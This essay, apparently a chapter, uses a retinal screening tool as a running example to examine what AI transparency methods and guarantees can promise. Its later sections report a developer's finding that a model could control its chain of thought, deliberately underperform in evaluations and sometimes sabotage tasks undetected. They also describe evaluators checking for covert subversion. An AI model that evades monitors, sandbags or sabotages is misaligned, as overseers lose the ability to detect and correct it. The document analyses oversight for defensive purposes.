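Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, argue that high-risk settings require explanations with a logical guarantee. In their fictional example, two friends apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank's AI approves one and declines the other, but gives both the same explanation: they are aged 30 to 45 and earn between 50,000 and 70,000. Because this explanation fits both decisions, it cannot be the reason for either. They also cite tests in which explanations were consistent with different decisions up to 99.7% of the time for some combinations of data and model.

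Their alternative is an abductive explanation, a set of features that is enough to fix the result. Suppose a classifier κ gives the result c for an input whose features have the values v<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>2</sub> and so on. A set X of features is an abductive explanation if

for every possible input x: if x<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub> for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = c,

and if no smaller set within X has this property. A simple procedure finds one. It starts with every feature in the set, tries to remove them one at a time, and puts a feature back if the result could change without it.

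Their worked example is a tiny neural network with two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, that outputs 1 if either input is 1. This is the same rule as the simple tool's, with x<sub>1</sub> for the lesion and x<sub>2</sub> for the ring. For the photograph with a lesion and no ring, x<sub>1</sub> is 1 and x<sub>2</sub> is 0. If the procedure removes x<sub>1</sub>, the input could be (0, 0), which would change the output to 0, so the explanation must include x<sub>1</sub>. If it removes x<sub>2</sub>, the input could be (1, 0) or (1, 1), and the output is 1 for both, so the explanation can omit x<sub>2</sub>. The resulting explanation is that x<sub>1</sub> is 1, meaning there is a lesion. It doesn't mention the missing ring, to which SHAP gave a score of −1/8.

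A photograph with both a lesion and a ring has two abductive explanations, because either feature is enough by itself. The procedure returns whichever feature it tests for removal last, so a vendor could truthfully report the lesion every time and never mention the ring. An explanation guaranteed to be sufficient can therefore still be incomplete, and a clinic that distrusts its vendor needs checks that hold even if the vendor is trying to mislead it.

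Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that could change the result if they took other values. For the photograph with both the lesion and the ring, the set contains both features, because removing only one would not change the result. An ophthalmologist who saw this explanation would learn that the ring can affect the result.

The procedure can be slow because, although it needs only about one check per feature, each check requires a proof about every possible input. For decision trees and some other simple classifiers, computers can find an abductive explanation in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows manageably with the size of the problem. For random forests, which combine many trees, the problem is hard in theory, but in practice programs have solved it faster than the "anchors" method finds its rules, which have no guarantee.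 The screening tool is a neural network, and in 2022 Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no efficient solution for neural networks.

The explanations can also be too long to use. The definition requires the result to hold for every possible arrangement of the other pixels, including many that no camera would produce, so the smallest sufficient set for a retinal photograph might contain a large share of its pixels. Researchers have tried to shorten explanations by requiring only that the result hold with high probability, but for most models these explanations are even harder to compute exactly. So for now, logic-based methods clearly define what a faithful explanation would be, but they probably can't give the clinic one for its tool.

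### An impossibility result for attributions

SHAP and integrated gradients (the method that produced the retinal highlights) are popular partly because they satisfy mathematical conditions that seem reasonable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of these conditions prevent the methods' scores from reliably answering some of the questions people use them for.

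- Completeness: the scores for an input add up to the model's output for that input minus its average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is the same as it would be if its function were the whole model.

The theorem concerns how a model behaves near a particular input when one feature changes, such as whether brightening the ring would raise or lower the tool's result. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. They also assume that the range of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour under consideration near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe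 linear models correctly.

Now take any two behaviours, such as rising and falling, and any rule for guessing between them from the scores. Call the rule's specificity its lowest probability of correctly guessing "rising", over all models that rise. Call its sensitivity its lowest probability of correctly guessing "falling", over all models that fall. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

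A person who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would do equally well. The likelihood ratio of a guess of "falling" is the sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), and the theorem implies that this is at most 1 in the worst case.

An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature is the ring's brightness, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 0.5. Completeness requires its score to equal the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0. One model's output rises steadily from 0.2 at brightness 0 to 0.6 at 0.5 and keeps rising. Another model's output rises from 0.2 at brightness 0 to 0.8 at 0.4, then falls through 0.6 at 0.5 and keeps falling. The score is 0.4 for both models, but brightening the ring slightly would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any score,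 they can construct a model that has both by adjusting its behaviour further from the input.

This result concerns the worst case, so the scores might still be informative if such models are rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average cases. In one very simple family of models, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction of effect for between a quarter and half of the models. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores showed which way a feature pushed the output and whether it mattered at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and two methods based on the model's local slope could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

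The image results are less worrying for the clinic than they sound, because Bilodeau and colleagues tested individual pixels, ten per image. An ophthalmologist looks at clusters of highlighted pixels, which may be informative even if no single pixel is. But Bilodeau and colleagues also extend the theorem to groups of features, so the clinic cannot work out from the method's mathematical properties how often highlights would fall on the lesion for good and bad models.

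Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then running it many times to find out. To learn whether a tool depends on the ring, an engineer can add rings to photographs, remove them, vary their brightness, and record the results. This needs access to the tool but no attribution method.

### A contract for the explanation method

If the clinic relies on highlights to judge the tool, it is trusting the software that produces them. Natarajan, Binns and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say*, therefore argue that developers of explanation methods should provide contracts too, specifying when people can trust an explanation and for what. "It explains the model" is too vague a contract, because different uses require different information. For example, a method that shows rejected loan applicants what they could change to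 get a loan should not be trusted to find errors in the model or identify its most important features, and one that summarises predictions as simple rules should not be trusted to advise applicants.

Natarajan and colleagues think that the lack of contracts also makes these methods hard to criticise. Critics have faulted SHAP and counterfactual explanations (which describe a change that would have led to a different result) because people cannot act on them, but the original papers did not clearly promise that people could. SHAP divides up the difference from a baseline, as its definition requires, but the impossibility theorem shows that it fails at a different task that many of its users assume it performs.

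A contract for the clinic's highlights might have two clauses. The highlights must include the ring in at least 90% of photographs if removing it would change the tool's result by more than 0.1, and in at most 10% if removing it would change nothing. Highlights that leave out the ring would then be at least nine times as likely for a tool that ignores the ring as for one that depends on it. That would raise the ophthalmologist's odds from 4:1 to at least 36:1 if dependence on the ring were the only way the tool could fail. An engineer can test both clauses, but not a promise to "show what the AI is looking at".

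### A language model's stated reasoning

A language model can generate an explanation of its answer, and many models generate intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a screening tool built on such a model flags a photograph, its explanation might attribute the flag to bleeding near the optic nerve. The same network produces both the explanation and the result, but the explanation can still leave out what determined the result.

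An engineer can test for this by giving the model each case twice and adding an irrelevant note to the second copy, for instance that the referring doctor suspects disease. If the result changes, the note was responsible, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Suppose the note changes the result for 50 of 200 photographs, and the chain of thought mentions it for 20 of those 50. In the other 30, the stated reasoning omits a factor that changed the result. The test cannot certify that reasoning is faithful, because it finds only the omissions the engineer thought to look for.

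AI developers check models' chains of thought for misbehaviour, and call a model monitorable to the degree that its reasoning reveals misbehaviour. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because the reasoning only has to contain enough evidence for a monitor to catch the problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can better control its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

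The overview gives no figures for the decline, but The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as calling it "substantial". According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers had already co-authored a paper in 2025 that described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile". Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts were more concerned about the precedent. They feared that Astra's use of looped transformers, which can repeat internal steps without producing any text, would encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read.

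Lower monitorability makes clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence that a model is well behaved. Suppose a well-behaved model's reasoning looks clean in 98% of tests, while a badly behaved model's reasoning reveals bad behavior in 90% and looks clean in the other 10%. Clean reasoning then has a likelihood ratio of 9.8, which would raise the probability that the model is well behaved from 0.8 to about 0.975. If the badly behaved model's reasoning reveals bad behavior in only 40% of tests, the ratio is about 1.6, and the probability rises only to about 0.87.

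The same problem affects another of OpenAI's findings. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitors may have missed more of its misbehaviour. For example, if both models misbehaved in 2% of tasks, and the monitors caught 80% of Sol's cases but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags. How likely the second explanation is depends on how much the monitors relied on the chain of thought rather than on the models' actions. OpenAI stresses that its most worrying results came from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. It also concludes that developers need ways to audit models that do not depend on the chain of thought.

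### Accounts of internal mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often explain a network's behaviour by identifying a circuit, a small part of the network that they think is responsible for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define a circuit's error as the share of inputs for which its output differs from the whole network's. A network can contain many circuits with no error, even though each would seem to be an ideal explanation.

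Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough for them to examine every circuit. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits with no error. They then tried to interpret each circuit by matching its units to logical operations such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer interpretations, so toy networks with a single task may exaggerate the problem of multiple interpretations.

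Larger models have the problem too. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2, an older language model, works out which of two people in a sentence received something. They found one sub-network that did the task, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. Each sub-network used less than 4% of GPT-2's connections and got every test sentence right, but the two shared only 4.1% of their combined connections. When they ran the search 20 times, the sub-networks used 7,382 different connections in total, and only 11 appeared in all 20.

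Chen and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, a model will contain several accurate circuits with little overlap. Roughly, each connection adds a small amount to the output, and there are so many combinations of connections that some very different ones add up to almost the same total. If the model scores the right answer well above the others, the small differences between these totals do not change the answer.

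The low overlap may exaggerate how different the circuits are. The 11 shared connections alone could do the task more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues reply that even the most important connections are dispensable, because they split the task into two types of sentence and found accurate sub-networks for each type that avoided the three most important connections. But Makou and colleagues found in five other language models that circuits can differ in structure and still do the same thing. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but they worked about as well on the other kinds of words, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

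The result also depends on how strictly the circuit is tested. Makou and colleagues compared a test that keeps only the circuit's own connections with a common, looser one that keeps every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher on the looser test. Disabling a circuit to see whether performance falls can also mislead. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task about as much as disabling its own circuit, because circuits made of large components share most of them across tasks. When they defined circuits by individual neurons, only those for closely related tasks overlapped.

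Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict or control the system. That seems right for the clinic, as long as the predictions hold for the cases its contract covers. But if a circuit that detects lesions and a circuit that detects the ring both reproduce the tool's results on the hospital's photographs without error, testing the lesion circuit on those photographs can't rule out that the tool relies on the ring.

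Uniqueness matters even less when someone uses a circuit in a mathematical proof that a model reaches a certain accuracy, because one valid argument is enough, even if a different circuit would have supplied another. But the proof must bound how much the rest of the network could change the result, which a test on sample inputs cannot do.

### Faithful but irrelevant

A true statement about a model's internals may be irrelevant to what the trustor needs to know. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activity with their activity on a question about another country, the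 answers hardly changed. The model depends on these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about the particular question, as they would if they stored facts about capitals.

A tool that responds only to large lesions might miss half the diseased eyes and so break the clinic's contract. Its highlights would still be completely faithful, and they would fall on the lesion in every photograph it flagged, just as a good tool's would.

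Suppose that out of 100 tools like the vendor's, 80 are good, 10 depend on the ring and 10 miss small lesions. Perfectly faithful highlights would let the ophthalmologist rule out the 10 that depend on the ring. Of the remaining 90 tools, 80 are good, so the probability that hers is good would be 0.89, just below her threshold of 0.9. To find out whether her tool misses small lesions, she has to examine the photographs that it did not flag.

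## State what a transparency guarantee promises and on what assumptions

When an AI tool highlights parts of a photograph it has flagged, the ophthalmologist learns nothing about the diseased eyes it missed. A transparency guarantee covers a stated range of cases, such as every photograph taken with the clinic's camera, and includes error rates and the assumptions behind them. In a good guarantee, those rates hold even if the vendor tries to cheat. Highlights can have error rates too, but a vendor who learns which highlights clinics look for can change those rates by designing software to produce them.

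### Completeness, soundness and the odds

These error rates come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim. Few practical checks achieve this, so let c be the lowest probability that the check accepts a true claim from an honest prover. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false claim with a probability above s, the soundness error.

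For the clinic, the prover is the vendor and the claim is that the tool keeps its contract. The check accepts a good tool with probability at least c and a bad one with probability at most s. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is therefore at least c/s, and

odds after acceptance ≥ odds before × c/s.

If c is 0.95 and s is 0.05, acceptance multiplies the odds by at least 19. The ophthalmologist's odds rise from 4:1 to at least 76:1, and her probability from 0.80 to about 0.99. This exceeds the probability of about 0.983 that she needs to stop checking the tool's results. If the check rejects the tool, her probability falls to 0.17 or less.

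The bound assumes that vendors of good tools follow the procedure. If half of them refuse to take part and every vendor of a bad tool does, the ratio falls to 9.5.

An ordinary test on patients' photographs can be a check of this kind. Earlier, the clinic's tool flagged all of the first 20 diseased eyes. That result has a likelihood ratio of about 31 if a good tool flags 95% of such eyes and a bad one flags 80%. But if the clinic accepted only tools that flag all 20, c would be only 0.36, so it would reject almost two thirds of good tools. A test on 60 diseased eyes that allows up to six misses has a c of 0.97 and an s of 0.03. Passing this test gives about the same likelihood ratio, but the test rejects only 3% of good tools.

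That value of s applies to tools that flag at most 80% of diseased eyes. A tool that flags 90% also breaks the contract but would pass the larger test 61% of the time. A guarantee therefore has to state which failures it covers. It also has to limit the number of attempts. If a bad tool has a 5% chance of passing and the vendor can try 20 times with new photographs and report only a pass, the tool has a 64% chance of passing at least once.

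### When the assumptions might be false

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumptions behind the clinic's guarantee are false, perhaps because the vendor saw the test photographs in advance or installed a different model from the one it submitted, and that the check then accepts every tool. A good tool passes with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1, or 0.955, and a bad one with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1, or 0.145. The ratio of these probabilities is about 6.6 instead of 19, and the ophthalmologist's probability that the tool is good rises only to about 0.96. She can rely on the tool, but she should keep checking its results.

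In general, if the assumptions fail with probability f, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − f)c + f] / [(1 − f)s + f].

The numerator of this fraction is at most 1 and the denominator is at least f, so the ratio is at most 1/f. If f is 10%, the ratio cannot exceed 10, however much s improves.

| Chance that the assumptions fail | Ratio if c = 0.95 and s = 0.05 | Probability, starting from 0.80 | Ratio if s were 0 |
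|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0.987 | No limit |
| 1% | 16 | 0.985 | 95 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 0.975 | 19 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 0.963 | 9.6 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.941 | 4.8 |

A vendor might advertise a soundness error of one in a billion. If f is 10%, the ratio is about 9.6, compared with 8.8 for a soundness error of one in a hundred. The clinic would do better to ask what could make the assumptions fail than to focus on the soundness error.

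Repeating the check doesn't help much if every repetition depends on the same assumptions. A second pass raises the ratio from 6.6 to 8.9, but a third lowers it to 8.7, because a working check sometimes rejects a good tool and a broken one never does. Passing two checks whose assumptions fail independently gives a combined ratio of about 43, so the clinic would learn more from a different kind of check than from repeating the first. The possibility that the check is broken doesn't weaken the evidence from a rejection here, because a broken check never rejects anything.

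### Models that prove their answers

A model's average accuracy doesn't guarantee that any one of its answers is correct. Amit and colleagues imagine Bob, a student who asks a language model an algebra question. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but not whether it is right this time. Amit and colleagues propose training models to prove each answer to a verification program, which sends the model queries, reads its replies, and accepts or rejects the answer. A person writes the program and proves mathematically that its soundness error, the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, is small.

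To prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, a model has to supply only two numbers, 1 and −1. The program checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159, and that 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. The second check shows that any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides 53, so none can be larger than 53. No wrong answer can pass, so s is 0. According to a Paper Notes summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, one training method produced a model that proved 96% of its answers to such questions.

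The 96% is an average over typical questions, but soundness holds for every question. If the training goes badly, the model will fail to prove many of its answers, but Bob will not believe a false one. Amit and colleagues also show that a model that proves a share β of its answers must be right at least β − s of the time.

For tasks with such a verifier, this overcomes Buijsman's objection that a good track record does not show whether a system is right about the case at hand. The verifier must be more efficient than the model, or the user could compute the answer directly. Nobody has a program that can reliably check from a photograph whether an eye is diseased, and if the clinic had one, it would not need the vendor's tool.

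*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* came out in 2025. By then, a variant of one of its training methods was already in wide use, and AI developers still often train models this way, by rewarding answers that a program can verify. But training does not transfer the verifier's soundness to the model, so the guarantee covers only answers that a sound verifier has checked.

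### Merlin–Arthur classifiers

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applies completeness and soundness to highlights. Its classifier, Arthur, sees only a small part of each image. One program, Merlin, selects parts that should lead Arthur to the right answer, and another, Morgana, selects parts that should lead it to a wrong one. Arthur has no information about which program made the selection, and can answer "don't know".

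Morgana is there to stop Merlin and Arthur from developing a private code. Suppose each image shows either a boat or an island, and every image contains both sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, but the patches would not explain anything. Morgana breaks this code by sending a patch of sky from a picture of a boat. To avoid mistakes, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, and Merlin has to send something that distinguishes boats from islands.

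Wäldchen and colleagues prove that high completeness and soundness guarantee informative features, under certain conditions. They measure a feature's precision, which is the probability that an image containing it belongs to the same class as the image it came from. Let ε<sub>c</sub> be the completeness error, or how often Arthur fails to give the right answer from Merlin's selections, and ε<sub>s</sub> the soundness error, or how often Morgana's selections produce a wrong answer. If the two classes are the same size, Merlin's average precision is at least

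1 − ε<sub>c</sub> − rε<sub>s</sub> / (1 − ε<sub>c</sub> + rε<sub>s</sub>), where r = κ/α.

α measures how well Morgana finds persuasive features compared with Merlin, and κ measures how much more concentrated a set of features can be in one class than in the other. If both errors are 0.05 and both α and κ are 1, the precision is at least 0.90. Raising κ to 6 lowers the bound to 0.71, and raising it to 20 lowers the bound to 0.44, which is below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss.

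Their example of a high κ involves six different fish and six different fruits. One class contains six images with one fish each and one image with all six fruits. The other contains six images with one fruit each and one image with all six fish. Each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so seeing one gives no information about the class. Merlin and Arthur can still use fish to signal the first class, because Morgana can exploit this only in the one image where all the fish appear together. Both errors are just 1/7.

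Nobody can currently confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues tested their bound on pairs of handwritten digits, and the measured precision was always above it, which is encouraging but limited evidence. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on their method, repeats the warning about κ and says an exhaustive search for the best Morgana is infeasible for high-dimensional data such as photographs.

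The method caught a deliberate deception in an experiment with census data. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier to accept only men and penalised Merlin for revealing that it relied on sex. When they ignored soundness, Merlin hid the discrimination by sending "education" for men and "working hours" for women. When they required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin either revealed "sex" or, under a heavier penalty, hid it so well that Arthur's accuracy fell to 45% and the discrimination stopped. However, they had removed marital status and relationship from the data. With those included, Merlin could use them as substitutes for sex.

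They suggest that an auditor could test a company's hiring classifier with the auditor's own Morgana, which would have to be as powerful as the company's Merlin. An auditor could test a screening tool the same way. But the guarantee is only that the highlighted features distinguish the classes in the data, as the camera's ring did at the hospital. A Merlin–Arthur version of the tool could therefore highlight the ring and still satisfy the guarantee, and the ophthalmologist would have to recognise that the ring has nothing to do with disease.

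### Answers that people can check

OpenAI researchers tried a similar contest with written solutions to school mathematics problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to predict whether a solution was correct, then trained a larger one to play two roles. The larger model earned rewards for convincing the small one, with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role. They repeated this for several rounds, adding the new solutions to the small model's training data.

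Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to judge. Over the rounds of the contest, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. However, the helpful model solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the paper calls a "legibility tax".

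This gives the clinic no value of s to put in the formula. Kirchner and colleagues trained new models to fool the verifiers. After the first round, they found no successful attack on verifiers with a hundredth of the larger model's computing power, but some attacks on verifiers with a thousandth of it kept succeeding until the fifth. They call their attacks "far from complete". They measured failure rates against particular attackers, and a stronger attacker could do better. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which also uses trained verifiers, notes that researchers who can inspect a model's internals have obtained stronger guarantees, but their methods do not yet scale to models as large.

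Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, derive bounds for a person who sometimes makes mistakes. They imagine a language model that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, picks one at random, and compares it with the official records. If there is a conflict and J requirements on the list, each correct check will find it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says. Suppose that q is the highest probability that a false claim survives a correctly performed check, and that the person performs a check correctly with probability at least h. The claim then survives with probability at most

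1 − h(1 − q).

Each pass multiplies the evidence by one over this number, and the organiser accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a target set in advance. If the list has 100 requirements, she would need 299 random checks to bring the soundness error below 0.05, even if she made no mistakes, so it would be quicker to check all 100.

Random checks work better when each one is more likely to reveal an error. For example, a person can check whether a large table of numbers is the product of two others by multiplying the two in full, or by using a quick random test that catches a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare the two methods for a person with a fixed amount of effort. Full multiplication is exact in principle, but they assume the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so the soundness error (the chance of accepting a wrong product) could be as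 high as 0.062. Five quick tests reduce it to 0.033, and a correct product still passes at least 91% of the time. The ratio c/s is about 28 for the five tests and 15 for full multiplication, where c is the chance that a correct product passes and s is the soundness error.

These figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is for people. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, its soundness error would fall to 0.034. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with language models in both roles but did not test people, so nobody yet knows how reliable people are when a model's answers are meant to mislead them.

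### Cryptographic proofs

The vendor may run the tool on its own servers and return only the results to the clinic. The clinic then can't tell whether the model that read today's photographs is the one that passed the test. The vendor can settle this with a cryptographic proof. It publishes a short string of characters that fixes the model's internal numbers without revealing them. It then attaches to each result a proof that the fixed model computed it from the clinic's photograph.

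These are usually zero-knowledge proofs. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains that such proofs convince the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The vendor can therefore keep its model secret. Designers can make the soundness error tiny, but for most of these systems that bound holds only against provers who cannot solve certain problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. The bound also depends on the proof software having no serious bugs.

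The main obstacle has been the amount of computation that proofs require. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that the zkGPT system can prove a result from GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters, in under 25 seconds, which is 185 to 279 times faster than earlier systems. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) splits the computation into small pieces and merges their proofs into one. According to the paper, this works for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and neither the size of the proof nor the time to verify it grows with the model. That claim does not cover the time needed to produce the proof. *NanoZK* (2026), a more recent system for language models, builds proofs layer by layer.

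On its own, such a proof gives the clinic no reason to believe that the tool meets its contract. If the vendor honestly runs a bad model, every result will still come with a valid proof. The probability of a valid proof is the same for good and bad tools, so the likelihood ratio is 1, however small the soundness error.

The proof is useful when combined with a test. Suppose that 6 of the 10 percentage points in f came from the risk that the vendor would swap the model after the test. Proofs that remove this risk reduce f to 4%. This raises the original guarantee's ratio from 6.6 to 10.8 and the ophthalmologist's probability from 0.963 to 0.977. She could stop checking at 0.983, but the probability is still just short of that because the test photographs may not represent her patients.

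*VeriLoRA* also distinguishes proofs of testing from proofs of training. A proof of testing certifies a model's accuracy or fairness on a dataset while keeping both the model and the data secret. A proof of training certifies how the model got its parameters, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes such proofs for large language models. A proof of testing could be evidence about the contract, but the clinic would still need to know who chose the dataset.

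### Documentation and legal duties to explain

Most institutional guarantees do not come with a value of c or s, but we can still ask what they promise, to whom, and which failures would let a bad system pass. Documentation is the simplest guarantee. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to state the accuracy that users can expect and the known circumstances that could reduce it. That is close to a contract in the sense used here. But the vendor of a bad tool can claim 95% accuracy as easily as the vendor of a good one, so how far users can rely on the statement depends on how likely someone is to check it and what happens to the vendor if it is false.

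The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet ran an automated credit check on her. Her demand for an explanation reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must explain the procedure "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how, and handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court suggests it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

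The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful. The customer cannot check whether it is, because she sees neither the model nor other people's data. If the company says that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much she may see. The ruling also prevents countries from adopting a blanket rule that denies access whenever trade secrets are at stake. So, at least in disputed cases, the guarantee includes a verifier with more access than the customer. But no law specifies how often that verifier would catch a false explanation.

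This right is meant to let people understand and challenge decisions. The AI Act also gives a right to an explanation to people significantly affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems. This second right covers uses such as credit scoring and recruitment but generally not medical devices, so it would probably not help the clinic's patients.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The two companies and four others also signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes a commitment to outside audits. Such evaluators could in principle vouch for a model to people who have no access to it, if those people trust the evaluators. The terms the companies have since agreed affect how much a favourable report should change anyone's mind.

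One weakness is the range of cases tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The clinic faces the same difficulty when a vendor's results come from a hospital with better cameras.

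Another assumption is that the evaluator is independent. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays Faculty for that work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. If commercial pressure could make an evaluator approve anything, it belongs in f, and more thorough testing would not compensate for it.

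The companies and evaluators also disagreed about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over reports. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, but said it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to the work. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

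On 15 October, Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, with exceptions that include customer data, exchanges with lawyers and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it considers a redaction excessive.

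Being able to announce a redaction helps preserve the value of a clean report as evidence of safety. Suppose evaluators would report a problem in 80% of unsafe models and, mistakenly, in 5% of safe ones. A clean report, meaning one that lists no problems, has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, in favour of safety. If the company could secretly remove half of the reported problems, unsafe models would appear to have clean reports 60% of the time and safe ones 97.5% of the time, and the ratio would fall to about 1.6. If readers could see that something was missing, they would not mistake a censored report for a clean one, and the ratio would stay at 4.75 for a clean report.

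OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, a behaviour it calls subversion, by examining four claims:

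- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong tests do not elicit it;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims are much more precise than a promise that a model is "safe", but some are harder to establish than others. For example, the evidence that models have not attempted subversion is only as good as OpenAI's monitors are at detecting it. If the monitors catch 40% of attempts, a model that tried once would have a 60% chance of a clean record, and one that tried five times would have about an 8% chance if the monitors' misses are independent. That independence is hard to assume, because OpenAI found in its own tests that its model Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected when told to evade monitoring.

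OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

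The published terms do not include an estimate of how often the evaluators would miss a real problem. The companies could estimate this by training some models to misbehave in known ways, mixing them with ordinary ones, and counting how many the evaluators miss. This failure rate would not be the true soundness error, because a model might misbehave in ways that nobody thought to plant, but it would give readers a rough value of s for a favourable report.

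## Test whether people's trust changes as specified

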